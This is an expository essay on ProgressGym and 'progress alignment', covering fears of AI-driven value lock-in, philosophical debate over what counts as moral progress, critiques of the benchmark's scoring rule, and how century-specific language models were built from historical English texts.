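# Simulating moral progress with language models trained on historical texts

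## The fear that AI will fix present values in place, and the proposed remedy

Progress alignment is a proposal to train artificial intelligence so that the values it expresses keep changing as human morality improves, instead of staying as they were when it was built. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets out the proposal and provides tools for studying it: texts from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century, language models representing each century, and tests of whether an algorithm can keep up with the moral change between them. Most methods in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on the goals and values people want them to have, aim to match the preferences people hold now. Qiu and colleagues think this is dangerous because whole societies have held terrible moral views without noticing, and ours may hold some too.

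### How a model picks up the morals of its time

A language model is a program that learns to write by learning to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In this first phase, called pretraining, the model absorbs grammar, facts, and the attitudes of the people who wrote the text. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples so that it answers questions and follows instructions.

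The part of fine-tuning that most directly shapes a model's values relies on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those marks, and developers adjust the language model until its answers earn high predicted scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs without a reward model, making the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. Under both methods, the standard for a good answer is what the people marking the pairs preferred at the time.

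Suppose engineers in a slaveholding society pretrain a language model on the society's books, sermons, statutes and newspapers, then hire a few thousand citizens, none of them enslaved, to compare its answers. For a question about whether an owner may sell a child away from its mother, one answer explains that the law allows it and suggests a fair price, while the other says that nobody can own a child. Most of the citizens prefer the first. RLHF or DPO will then push the model toward answers of that kind, and the better the engineers do their job, the more reliably it will produce them. The pretraining data probably included some abolitionist pamphlets, but the majority's preferences train the model not to take that side. Schools then adopt the model, magistrates consult it, and the next generation grows up with its advice.

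Nothing has gone wrong here by the usual standard of alignment, since the model does what the majority wants. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) argue in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical, and that an AI serving them will then produce bad results. In a footnote they raise the harder question of what designers should do when a whole society is morally mistaken. They don't answer it, but they point to the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who holds that certain institutions and social practices lower the risk of such errors.

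### Value lock-in

If the model's advice also keeps the next generation from changing its mind, the result is value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes dominant and so persistent that it is very hard to correct later. The idea that technology can do this predates language models. Gabriel and Ghazavi cite the political theorist Langdon Winner's 1980 example of the low bridges that Robert Moses designed for New York. The bridges limited public transport from poorer, mostly non-white neighbourhoods to wealthier public spaces, and bridges stay in place whatever later residents think of their purpose. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the concept of value lock-in through AI to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2005.

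In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender and Gebru (2021) described a milder form called "value-lock". Social movements change how people talk about, for instance, police violence, but a model trained on old text keeps the old framing. Bender and Gebru doubted that even big companies would retrain large models often enough to keep up, because retraining is so expensive. Frequent, well-curated updates would largely solve that problem, but not the one that worries Tianyi Qiu, who led the 2024 work. If a model influences people as well as learning from them, their values may stop changing, and a company that collects new preferences every month will get much the same ones each time. Qiu warns in a funding application, *Moral Progress in AI to Prevent Premature Value Lock-in*, that lock-in could follow even if developers repeated RLHF at every time step.

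The philosopher William MacAskill made value lock-in a central topic of his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. In his review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson described lock-in as the point after which the values that govern action no longer change, and said he disagreed with this part of the book. MacAskill has since become warier of the term, and in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) he prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under their definition, before a global value lock-in it is uncertain which of many different values powerful actors will end up with. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever leave it. Lock-in in this sense comes in degrees, and a locked-in society may keep changing in other ways.

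One of the mechanisms in MacAskill's essay resembles the slaveholding example. Moral views may improve partly because older people die and are replaced by younger people who don't share all of their parents' convictions. Once people can design the minds that come after them, most of which MacAskill expects to be AI systems, they can make those minds agree with the prevailing morality. That would end this source of progress even if no dictator enforced that morality.

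MacAskill has in mind AI far more advanced than today's. Qiu argues that lock-in could happen with the chatbots of 2024, given how many roles they already fill, and that a permanent lock-in would be about as bad as human extinction, or worse. The studies Qiu cites show that models can change people's opinions, which is a much smaller effect than permanently fixing a civilisation's opinions.

### The argument of 2024

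Laid out in steps, the case that Qiu and colleagues make runs as follows.

1. AI systems influence what their users believe, including what they believe about right and wrong.
2. Developers train these systems on data that carry present-day beliefs, errors included.
3. AI systems may therefore hand present errors back to people and entrench them across society.
4. In the past, moral progress (improvement in moral beliefs or practices, such as the abolition of slavery) worked against entrenchment of this kind.
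5. AI systems should therefore learn how moral progress happens and carry it on, and developers can feasibly build this into alignment training.

Whether AI changes beliefs, what its training data contain, and whether the combination entrenches errors are empirical questions. As evidence that AI changes beliefs, Qiu and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, in which writing with an opinionated model affected people's views. Moral views might be more resistant, because moral judgment depends a lot on emotion and people may not want moral advice from something that seems to have none. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), whose title gives its main finding, tested this in two pre-registered studies, for which the researchers fixed their plan in advance. They also tested whether a shift lasts for weeks and whether it affects people's opinions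 of real policies.

The claim about training data is the safest of the five, and if anything too generous. Bender and Gebru point out that text from the internet does not represent people's current beliefs evenly. The developers of GPT-2, an early language model, gathered its training text by following links posted on Reddit. A 2016 survey found that 67 percent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. Filtering then removes more text, including some writing by minorities whose vocabulary is on a list of banned words. So a model may entrench the views of the people who write most online, which may not be the majority's views.

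In 2024, entrenchment was still mostly a prediction. People who change their minds after talking to a chatbot also talk to friends, read, and change their minds again. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), which Qiu co-wrote, looked for the effect in records of real use and reported drops in diversity consistent with it.

The claim that moral progress corrected past errors is partly historical and partly a moral judgment, since somebody has to decide that a given change was for the better. Few people would hesitate to say this about the end of slavery, but they would about many other changes. One of the first readers to comment on *ProgressGym* at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, asked "Moral progress? Or moral decay?" The historical part is also difficult. According to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023), MacAskill counts the campaign against slavery that began in the late eighteenth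 century among the most important changes of values ever. But MacAskill also argues that slavery might never have ended without the early abolitionists. If abolition depended on a few people, it is not obvious that a general mechanism produced it, or that a program could have learned such a mechanism from the texts of 1750.

Experiments can test whether AI can carry moral progress forward, but they cannot establish on their own that it should. Qiu and colleagues offered two families of algorithms as a first demonstration and described their results as "merely exploratory and far from conclusive". They also wrote that technical methods need social and governance measures alongside them. The case for this remedy is weaker than the warning about entrenchment, because someone could accept the warning and still prefer another response, such as getting training data from a wider range of people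 or keeping AI out of moral instruction.

### Four tasks

Qiu and colleagues describe the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step on something it can't see directly. Here, the AI can't see the state of human values, only signs of it, such as people's answers to questions. What the AI shows people can also influence what they value next. A scoring rule rates the whole course of events. The conference slides, PKU-Alignment's *ProgressGym*, propose "some measure of moral progress" for that rule and add in brackets "but what exactly?"

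From this description the paper derives four tasks.

Researchers first have to collect data on values. Answers from a carefully chosen sample of people are easy to use, but there are few of them and each contains little information. Ordinary text is plentiful and rich, but the people who produce it don't represent any population well. Researchers can't correct for this bias without knowing how the text came to be written and kept.

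The next step is to model how values change. One option is to treat values as a time series, as an economist treats prices. Another is to simulate a society of interacting agents. Language models have made this easier, but it is still hard to do realistically. The texts in ProgressGym have no notes on their social setting, so they provide little information for setting up such a simulation.

Someone must also choose the values to aim at. The simplest rules are to use people's current values at each step (a lifelong algorithm) or to project past changes forward and aim at the projection (an extrapolative algorithm). A program could in principle learn a better rule by trial and error, but human history happened only once, so it would need realistic synthetic histories to train on. It might also learn to score well on a flawed measure of progress without producing any actual progress.

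The last task is to put the chosen values into the AI, usually through further training. The effects of this training do not always carry over to new situations, and nobody knows whether it will work on systems more capable than people. The paper also lists other methods, such as building software around a finished model, intervening during pretraining, and creating incentives in the model's environment.

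ProgressGym covers only part of this area, and it relies entirely on learning from data. Qiu and colleagues also take seriously an approach based on reasoning, in which AI helps people do moral philosophy. The slides connect this with Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. This approach is attractive because moral progress often seems to involve new concepts. A method that extends trends can strengthen or weaken ideas already in the texts, but it is much less clear how it could produce a new one. The paper calls this a foundational challenge for its approach.

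### The project and what became of it

Qiu led the project while finishing an undergraduate degree in computer science at Peking University. Five of the six authors worked there, most of them students, and the sixth was at Cornell. They belonged to PKU-Alignment, a research group that also makes widely used tools for safer training. The name ProgressGym refers to OpenAI Gym, a set of standard practice environments that early reinforcement learning researchers shared for testing their methods. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted the paper for its 2024 track on datasets and benchmarks and selected it as a "spotlight".

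In the summer of 2024 Qiu also applied for money on Manifund, a site where donors back projects directly. Qiu asked for $10,000 for computing, between $2,000 and $50,000 for contests and workshops, and possibly more for experiments on how AI might help people reflect morally. The application raised nothing. In it, Qiu estimated that the equivalent of fewer than three people in the AI safety community were working on the problem full-time. Qiu also wrote that the longer research programme of progress alignment was not, as a whole, a project of PKU-Alignment or of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where Qiu was then an intern. One likely failure Qiu listed was building something that worked but that no major AI company adopted.

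There are few signs that others have adopted ProgressGym. The code repository, which PKU-Alignment (2024) opened on 1 July 2024, had 22 stars (users' bookmarks) in May 2025, and its last recorded change was on 30 March 2025. PKU-Alignment lists about 1,600 stars for another of its repositories, which is for a safer version of RLHF. Outside researchers were supposed to enter their own algorithms on a public leaderboard, but an undated copy of PKU-Alignment's *ProgressGym-LeaderBoard* shows only "Runtime error", with the latest edits six months old. The texts and models are available in the *ProgressGym* collection on Hugging Face.

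Little activity in the repository is weak evidence that the wider research has stopped, since Qiu had planned from the start to continue it elsewhere. The Foresight Institute's undated profile, *Tianyi Alex Qiu*, lists Qiu as an AI safety fellow at Anthropic in London, still working on how AI could help people seek truth and make moral progress.

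## Deciding what counts as moral progress

A program that simulates moral change can measure how far a society's values move and in which direction, but it can measure progress only if someone specifies which direction is better. In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) imagines twenty-six settings on which cultures can differ, each running from −1 to +1. One setting might be racial equality, with a score of +0.8 in a society that considers it very good and −0.3 in one that thinks people should favour their own race. Another might be sexual purity. The scores would change over a few simulated centuries, but they would not show whether the society had become better.

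Three separate questions about a change in values are easy to confuse: whether researchers can measure it, whether they can predict it, and whether it was for the better. An economist might correctly predict from rising incomes that a country will come to accept divorce, without having a view on whether it should. The end of slavery was an improvement, but it would have been very hard to predict.

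Schwitzgebel proposes a survey of moral values across many cultures and centuries to decide between two theories. On the random walk theory, a culture's values drift, and people at any time approve of the values they happen to have. On the arc of history theory, there are correct values, and cultures slowly approach them, with setbacks. If there is an arc, cultures close to certain values should stay close, and distant cultures should move toward them. If there is only a random walk, no value should be hard to leave, and trends should run both ways. A reader pointed out that a random walk with momentum would look like an arc, because it would keep going in whatever direction it first took. Schwitzgebel agreed, and said this was a reason to compare cultures instead of following one. ProgressGym's texts are overwhelmingly in English, so it mostly follows one culture.

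Even a clear trend in values would not show that they had improved. Schwitzgebel (2012) suggested a similar test in an earlier post, and conceded when challenged that one-way change is at best a necessary condition of progress. Magnetic values are also ambiguous evidence, because a society would be slow to leave its values whether it had found the moral truth or was in value lock-in.

### Four standards of improvement

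Peter Singer measures moral progress by the width of the moral circle, the range of beings whose interests people take into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Progress* summarises his view that reasoning can free people from bias toward their own group and lead them to give everyone's interests equal consideration. Singer credits this kind of reasoning with much of the movement away from feudalism, racism and sexism. His standard is easy to turn into test questions. A researcher could ask a model trained on each century's texts how much the suffering of a foreigner, a slave, a heretic and a horse matters, and compare the answers.

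Those answers would miss moral improvements that don't expand the moral circle. When a society stops treating masturbation or lending at interest as a sin, the same people count as before, but they have fewer pointless rules to obey and less to feel guilty about. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *De-Moralization and the Evolution of Invalid Moral Norms*, regard emancipation from "surplus moral constraints" as an important type of progress. They add that such rules can restrict people through their consciences long after the law stops enforcing them.

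Other philosophers look at moral understanding and practice more generally. In a 1977 article that Qiu and colleagues cite, Ruth Macklin asked whether a society's laws and customs show less tolerance of suffering and more respect for human dignity. Buchanan and Powell, in the 2018 book that Qiu and colleagues cite for their definition of progress, list nine kinds of improvement and allow that there may be more. People may comply better with valid moral norms, reason better about morality, or be more motivated to do right. They may acquire better moral concepts, or a better understanding of the virtues, of who has moral standing and of what morality is. They may begin to treat something as a moral matter when it is one, or stop doing so when it isn't.

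With a list like this, a simulation should probably keep separate scores, since a society can improve on one count and not on another. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of farm animals. People in Western societies have come to think that animals' interests matter, and many find factory farming hard to defend, but most of them still eat its products. Words like "valid" presuppose a standard, however, so someone has to decide which norms are valid before the scoring starts. Historical texts are also poor evidence of what people did. A model trained on the sermons and pamphlets of 1790 can reproduce what people wrote about cruelty, but a researcher who wants to know how many Africans were on slave ships that year has to look at shipping records. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, notes that philosophers sometimes call changes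 in attitudes "narrow" moral progress, and everything ProgressGym scores is narrow in this sense.

Philip Kitcher defines moral progress as "progress from" a problem rather than "progress to" a goal. In his account, the original problems were "altruism failures", in which members of a group ignored each other's wishes or interests, and morality developed to deal with them. A situation counts provisionally as a moral problem if somebody resents it. Researchers could therefore look for complaints in the texts of one century and check whether the arrangements of the next century resolved them. They would miss the complaints of people who could not write or whose writing nobody kept, and animals leave no written complaints. Solving one group's problem may also be catastrophic for another group. Virginia planters, for example, became better over time at solving their labour shortage by buying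 enslaved Africans.

Kitcher guards against this by imagining an ideal conversation among everyone affected, in which they all have full information and sympathy for each other. A solution is justified if all of them would endorse it on reflection. Nobody can hold such a conversation, but researchers can approximate parts of it by giving people, or models, new facts and opposing arguments and seeing which opinions they keep.

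This may not reveal much about the past. Thomas Nagel argues that people could always have worked out some moral reasons, such as those against slavery, but that nobody living under feudalism could have worked out the reasons for freedom of religion, however well they reasoned. A model trained on thirteenth-century texts might never produce those reasons, however long it ran. People also use reasoning to defend what they already believe. Elizabeth Anderson thinks that the powerful seldom notice their own moral blindness until protest or resistance forces them to, and cites British abolitionism and the American civil rights movement. A simulation that consists only of polite questions and answers doesn't include protest or resistance.

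### The sceptics' case

To anyone who holds today's moral views, the past looks worse the more it differs from the present. Schwitzgebel calls this close to true by definition. An ancient Spartan or a plantation owner in Virginia would have been just as confident of the opposite. The philosopher Charles Larmore describes stories of progress as "self-congratulation", and Jesse Prinz says that what people call moral progress is only moral conversion, which looks like progress to the converted because they judge it by their new values. *Value evolution*, a forum post, puts the objection most bluntly, saying that evidence can show that values changed, but no possible observation could show that they improved. *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time* describes the same objection applied to the future. Our descendants will probably condemn us, but if moral change is random, an AI that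 anticipates their opinions has only predicted which views will become popular.

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Michael Huemer treats the pattern of change in moral opinion as evidence of which moral views are correct. He holds that opinion about war, slavery, torture, execution, women's suffrage and colonisation has moved in one direction for centuries, in almost every country. He thinks the best explanation is that liberalism is objectively correct and humanity is slowly finding this out.

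Robin Hanson thinks wealth explains the shift toward liberal values better than moral learning does. In *Testing Moral Progress* (2015), a reply to Huemer, he cites research that finds two main factors in how values differ between nations, one of which tracks national wealth. Richer nations score higher on this factor at any given time, and a nation's score rises as it gets richer, suddenly if its wealth jumps suddenly. The factor covers many of the liberal values on Huemer's list. Worldwide moral learning can't easily explain why nations differ at a single moment, since they could all learn from each other. Hanson also doubts that values have converged. *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) compares changes in values to changes in clothing styles, which can also be a side effect of wealth and don't require anyone to discover an objectively correct way to dress.

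Hanson also argues that if people were learning moral truth rationally, their opinions should not follow a steady trend. Someone who knows that next year's evidence will make them care more about animals should care more about animals now. The writer Gwern makes the same point in *The Narrowing Circle*, saying that a person who knew their guess about a coin toss would be wrong would change it. This matters for any algorithm that extrapolates moral trends, because a predictable trend looks more like a side effect of something else than like learning.

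This argument wrongly assumes that a society reasons like one ideal mind. Gwern allows that unusually attentive people, or uncommitted young people, may see what others are too set in their ways to accept. If older people rarely change their minds, opinion can lag decades behind a good argument, and a forecaster could predict the change. But the forecaster would need to know which arguments are good, and a trend line doesn't show that.

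In later work Hanson gives a darker account, which he calls cultural drift. According to *Our Big Oops*, cultures used to improve by a kind of natural selection, as those with workable values outlasted others. Then a few hundred national cultures replaced hundreds of thousands of peasant ones, leaving much less variety to select from. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of a 2024 talk, adds that famine and war now kill off fewer cultures. Societies also admire activists who push for large changes that have little to do with survival. As a result, values change fast and almost nothing corrects them.

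Hanson worries about whether societies can sustain themselves, which is separate from whether they are good. Slaveholding societies, for example, prospered for centuries. If Hanson is right, drift removes one reason to expect values to improve, but it does not show that they have got worse. The sceptics also disagree about what causes values to change. *Value evolution* holds that people adopt new values when these suit the economic interests of the powerful, while Hanson thinks that recent changes have mostly happened regardless of adaptive pressure. The first explanation has trouble explaining why the circle of moral concern has widened. Sauer (2019) notes in *Butchering Benevolence* that standard evolutionary accounts seem unable to explain concern for beings who are of no strategic use as partners.

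Gwern mainly disputes the claim that the circle of moral concern has widened. Singer's book opens with a passage from the historian W. E. H. Lecky, in which concern spreads from the family to a class, a nation, a coalition of nations, all humanity and finally animals. Gwern replies that nearly everything above humans has dropped out of the circle. Greek cities consulted oracles on matters of state, and their citizens took the wishes and property of gods seriously. The dead have also lost standing. Families once kept up ancestral graves and made offerings, and the wealthy could pay for prayers in perpetuity. Now courts distrust attempts to bind property forever, few people can name their great-grandparents, and collectors and manufacturers have turned Egyptian mummies into paper, fuel and paint. Historians of progress don't count these changes as losses because they don't believe in gods or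 in the interests of the dead. Gwern objects that this assumes the conclusion, because these historians count every widening of the circle as progress and leave out the cases where it narrowed.

Gwern also describes changes that went back and forth. Some northern European peoples used little judicial torture before Roman rule, used a great deal under it, and then returned to juries and fines. They resumed torture when states revived Roman law, and later gave it up again. Infanticide went from a common practice to a crime. Opinion on abortion has varied so much that the direction of change depends on whether one counts a fetus as a person.

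Postcolonial critics object to the idea of progress because European thinkers used it to rank other societies as backward by European standards, and governments used the ranking to justify conquest. ProgressGym is open to a version of this objection because its material from later centuries mostly reflects English-speaking culture. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge the lack of cultural diversity and hope to reduce it.

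### What can be said in reply

In *Fireside Friday, June 23, 2023 (On Historical Judgement)* (2023), a historian rejects the view that we should judge the dead only by the values of their own society, calling it a serious misunderstanding of what historians do. The view would also be hard to apply, because people in the same society hold different values. Eighteenth-century Virginia contained planters, Quakers and enslaved people, and "the values of the society" usually means the values of those in charge.

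The charge that the present always wins is true of anyone who measures progress by closeness to present opinion. But people can also hold a principle today and find that the present violates it. Gwern does this with American prisons, where by one estimate 216,000 people were sexually abused in 2008, and asks whether this is really better than a fixed number of lashes. A principle against cruelty might favour the present on slavery and some earlier period on something else. The principle may still be mistaken, and people brought up differently might not share it, but it doesn't guarantee that the present wins.

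*Vindicating Moral Progress* describes how a change could be judged to be moral progress, using a plausible moral criterion and good evidence that the change met it. The abolition of slavery and the spread of rights that protect people's vital interests both qualify, without any need to show that history as a whole is improving. The philosopher Dale Jamieson also starts from clear cases, including the abolition of war and slavery, the reduction of poverty, the extension of liberty, and respect for animals and nature. Several rival moral theories can explain why these would be good. Jamieson concedes that the list may reflect the liberal culture that produced it, so agreement among theories popular in that culture gives the list only modest support.

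A purely procedural standard would count the planters' use of slavery to solve their labour shortage as moral progress, because it judges only how a society solves its problems, not the results. The planters learned from experience and solved the problem they had set themselves. Excluding their case requires a substantive judgement that owning people is wrong.

The fact that we would have believed otherwise in another century doesn't settle much either, since we would also have believed other things about disease. We trust modern medicine because it grew out of older medicine by finding errors in it, and some moral changes have a similar history, in which people dropped a belief after learning that its factual basis was false. This only partly helps with Gwern's examples. C. S. Lewis, whom Gwern quotes, remarked that people who stop executing witches because they no longer believe in them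 have learned a fact without becoming more humane. The same could be true of people who stopped making offerings to gods, and of some of the changes that optimists count as progress.

The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an emerging consensus on a modest view, in which progress is possible but not inevitable, has no fixed endpoint, is limited to particular places and parts of life, and can be reversed. This view is reasonable but awkward for a benchmark. It supports claims such as "this practice ended in this country, and that was good", but gives no reason to expect the average of nineteen moral dimensions to rise over a century of English texts.

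### What ProgressGym rewards

Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as "strictly value-neutral", with no prior assumption about the direction of moral progress, and present this as a protection against misuse. The description is accurate in one sense, since they supply no list of correct opinions and someone could run the same code on another culture's texts. But two of their three tests use what they call a "measure of progress", which gives more credit for closeness to later centuries than to earlier ones. PG-Predict applies this measure to the AI. PG-Coevolve applies it to the simulated people whom the AI has influenced, with the stated purpose of reflecting progress "as opposed to backwardness". The third test, PG-Follow, checks whether the AI matches the current century, which involves no judgment about improvement.

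Slavery illustrates the effect of this choice. The political theorist Jacob Levy, quoted on Reason's Volokh Conspiracy blog, insists that the transatlantic trade in chattel slaves was a new evil made possible by new capabilities and new ideologies, not a holdover from a cruder age. Suppose that English writers became steadily more willing to defend racial slavery from the fifteenth century to the eighteenth, and then steadily less willing. This simplifies the history, since the eighteenth century also had abolitionists. Consider two AI models, one that objects to racial slavery and one that defends it. The numbers below are invented and represent each model's similarity to each century on this issue. For each century, the scoring rule takes the model's best match with that century or any later one, then adds up the results.

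| | 15th | 16th | 17th | 18th | 19th | 20th | 21st | Score if the record stops in 1800 | Score on the full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objector | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 |
| Defender | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 4.9 |

If a researcher had scored the two models in 1800, the defender of slavery would have won easily. Up to that date the models have the same match scores in opposite order, and the defender comes out ahead only because its high scores come later. In PG-Coevolve, an AI that had persuaded people in 1650 to give up slavery would have lost points for it. With the full record the objector wins, which is the verdict most readers would want. The same rule produces both results, and it gets slavery right today because the record happens to continue past abolition.

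Like the researcher of 1800, researchers today have no record of later values. A model that copies the values of the twenty-first century exactly gets a perfect score. If people in the twenty-second century come to hold better views about prisons or animals, a model that already held those views would lose points wherever it differed from us, even though the project is meant to prevent value lock-in.

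The rule makes more sense as a test of prediction. The only way to test whether an algorithm that has seen no texts after 1600 can anticipate later values is to compare its output with the values of later centuries. A high score would then mean that the algorithm predicted how values changed. Treating that score as a measure of moral progress assumes that the changes were improvements, which is a separate judgement.

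ProgressGym makes a similar assumption in scoring models' answers. Its formal definition counts how often a model picks the "progressively-inclined" answer to each question. Some questions concern matters on which progress is disputed, such as whether a discovery about the origin of the universe is evidence of God's purposeful creation. If belief in God declines over the centuries, the score counts that decline, an example of Gwern's narrowing circle, as progress.

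Qiu and colleagues could instead have named a standard, such as Jamieson's list of clear cases, and scored every century against it, including our own. The eighteenth century would have scored lower for slavery regardless of what came after it. But someone would have to choose the standard and could write their own politics into it, which is the sort of misuse that neutrality was supposed to prevent. The neutral rule can be abused too, because a government that controlled most of what people published in the last century of the record would control the target.

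## Building models that stand for past periods

To test whether an algorithm can keep up with moral change, researchers need people from successive periods. Since people from past centuries are unavailable, Qiu and colleagues use language models in their place, two for each century. They call these human proxy models because each one answers questions for the people of its century.

Researchers can make a historical language model, one that reflects the texts of a past period, in two ways. They can train a modern model further on old texts, as ProgressGym does, or train a new one only on old texts. The main danger with both methods is leakage, in which knowledge or attitudes from after the period get into the model. A mention of steam trains in the output of a model of 1650 is a nuisance but easy to spot. Traces of the modern view of slavery would do more harm, because an algorithm that learned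 from the model might seem to predict abolition when it had only picked up those traces.

### Collecting and dating the texts

The ProgressGym corpus contains 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022. It combines four free collections: the Library of Congress's uploads to the Internet Archive; Project Gutenberg, a volunteer library of out-of-copyright books; Early English Books Online; and Pile of Law, a dataset of mostly American legal and official documents.

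| Collection | Documents | Average length (characters) | Approximate share of all characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Archive | 13,319 | 314,328 | 11% |
| Project Gutenberg | 3,130 | 309,769 | 3% |
| Early English Books Online | 60,221 | 115,688 | 18% |
| Pile of Law | 1,752,484 | 15,146 | 69% |

More than two thirds of the text is therefore legal or official, and American court records are no help with the fourteenth century.

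Sorting texts by century requires a date for each one. Qiu and colleagues discarded texts without a readable date and used the middle year where a catalogue gave only a range. But a text can have several dates. One sample in their paper, dated 1831, is an American abridgment of *Elements of Criticism* by Lord Kames, who died in 1782, and it quotes Shakespeare at some length. Including it is defensible because people in 1831 did read Kames and Shakespeare, but what people read in a period does not exactly match what they thought. Another sample, *The Lady Poverty*, an allegory about Saint Francis, has the original's date of 1269 but the English wording of a much later translator, so the thirteenth-century model learned the translator's choices as if they were medieval.

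The mix of sources also changes over time, and a change of genre can look like a change of values. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4 score a sample of passages for religion, democracy and three other themes, then trained a simpler statistical model to score the rest. Religion peaks in the sixteenth century and falls steeply after the seventeenth, which they connect with the Reformation and the Enlightenment. But Early English Books Online mostly covers the years before 1700 and includes many sermons, while later centuries have much more law. Statutes mention God less than sermons do, so the religion score could fall even if nobody's faith changed. The religion scores are also unreliable in the later period, because for the nineteenth and twenty-first centuries the statistical model was less accurate than giving every passage the same average score. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge the changing mix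 as a limitation and suggest reweighting the texts.

Reweighting can't bring in people who left no texts. More than 99 percent of the documents are in English, although most formal writing in thirteenth-century England was in Latin or French, and most people could not read any of the three. Any opinions of serfs that survive were written down by clerks, in the clerks' own words. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth describe a workshop they held in Zurich, where a participant named Ahmad argued that a historical model depends on which archives survived, which ones libraries have digitised and which languages dominate. Ahmad concluded that such a model condenses an archive and can't neutrally reconstruct a society.

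### Cleaning old text with a modern model

The text of scanned books is full of mistakes because optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns page images into text, often misreads old type. Qiu and colleagues first applied fixed rules that deleted modern descriptions of the documents, long runs of spaces, and sentences made up mostly of symbols or numbers. This removed 5 to 30 percent of the characters in a document, or 15 percent on average, most of which were probably useless.

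In the next, riskier step, the researchers cut the texts into pieces and passed each piece to Mistral-7B, a small modern language model chosen because of their budget. They prompted it to correct OCR errors, remove modern editors' notes, and translate old English and foreign languages into modern English, while staying as close as possible to the original.

A sample from 1491, a guide to caring for the dying, begins "When one of the lucky ones shall die", which is probably a misreading of an old phrase for a person who is likely to die. A reader can catch this mistake because the phrase makes little sense in context. Mistakes with moral words are harder to catch because the result still makes sense. In older English, for example, a woman's "honesty" could mean her chastity. If the cleaned text keeps "honesty", a model trained on it will learn that people admired truthful women. If the text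 says "chastity", the model will lose the connection people once made between sexual conduct and honour in general. One modern model made these translation choices for all nine centuries, and they affect what ProgressGym is supposed to measure.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, had a similar problem with another historical model, finding that modern AI systems for reading scans tended to insert modern facts into old pages. But leaving the errors in greatly reduces performance. In their experiments, a model trained on text from conventional OCR reached only 30 percent of the performance of one trained with the same amount of computing on human transcriptions of the same texts. Cleaning the OCR text with simple pattern-matching rules, which can't invent content, raised this to about 70 percent. Levine and colleagues are now building their own OCR system for old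 documents. ProgressGym's approach produces cleaner text sooner, but makes it less certain that the words are those of the original writers.

### Training Llama 3 on each century

Qiu and colleagues started from two sizes of Llama 3, a family of models that Meta released in 2024. One has 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and the other has 70 billion. They trained a separate copy of each size on each century's texts, which gave them eighteen models. The training worked like ordinary pretraining and by default went through the texts four times. The team searched for training settings that would "maximize the injection of historical values".

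The amount of modern text the model has already absorbed limits this method. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, the words and fragments of words that language models work with. At about four characters per token, the whole ProgressGym corpus has roughly ten billion, less than a thousandth as many, and each century accounts for only part of it. Further training can make old phrases and opinions more probable, but it does not delete what the model learned from modern text. Göttlich and colleagues compare a modern model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who can't unlearn that the Second World War followed.

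At this stage the models could continue a text but could not reliably answer questions, so Qiu and colleagues trained them on about 3,000 questions and answers from three public collections, Alpaca, LIMA and Dolly-15k. They used GPT-4 to select exchanges that were both "timeless", meaning they could have taken place at any point in the past thousand years, and "value-neutral", meaning a person with any beliefs could have taken part in them.

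Builders of financial models use much the same filter, because they want to test forecasts with a model that has not seen how the market moved. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes using GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to discard instruction examples that mention real people, dates or events. Most examples passed because they dealt with mathematics, programming or the format of an answer. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) sets out formally why filtering the pretraining text alone is not enough, since later information can also leak in through the instruction examples.

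But removing facts is easier than removing a modern manner, and a difference in manner matters more over eight centuries than over ten years of stock prices. An exchange about how to boil an egg may be timeless in content and still train the model to answer like a chatbot of 2023. The paper prints answers from two of the 70-billion-parameter models to a question about the relation between God and the King. The thirteenth-century model's answer was that people "in many monarchies" often consider the king to be appointed by God. This reads like an encyclopedia comparing political systems, and it is hard to imagine a subject of Henry III putting it that way. The twenty-first-century model's answer was that the relation depends on the cultural and religious context. The answers differ in the right direction, but both have the tone of a modern assistant.

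Qiu and colleagues report that their models have a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values, and they later trained a second set in the hope of improving this. Separate tests are needed to show whether either set reflects the values of its period.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and the real thing

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested how well a modern model can imitate writing from 1905 to 1914. If a good prompt were enough, there would be no need to train a model on texts from the period.

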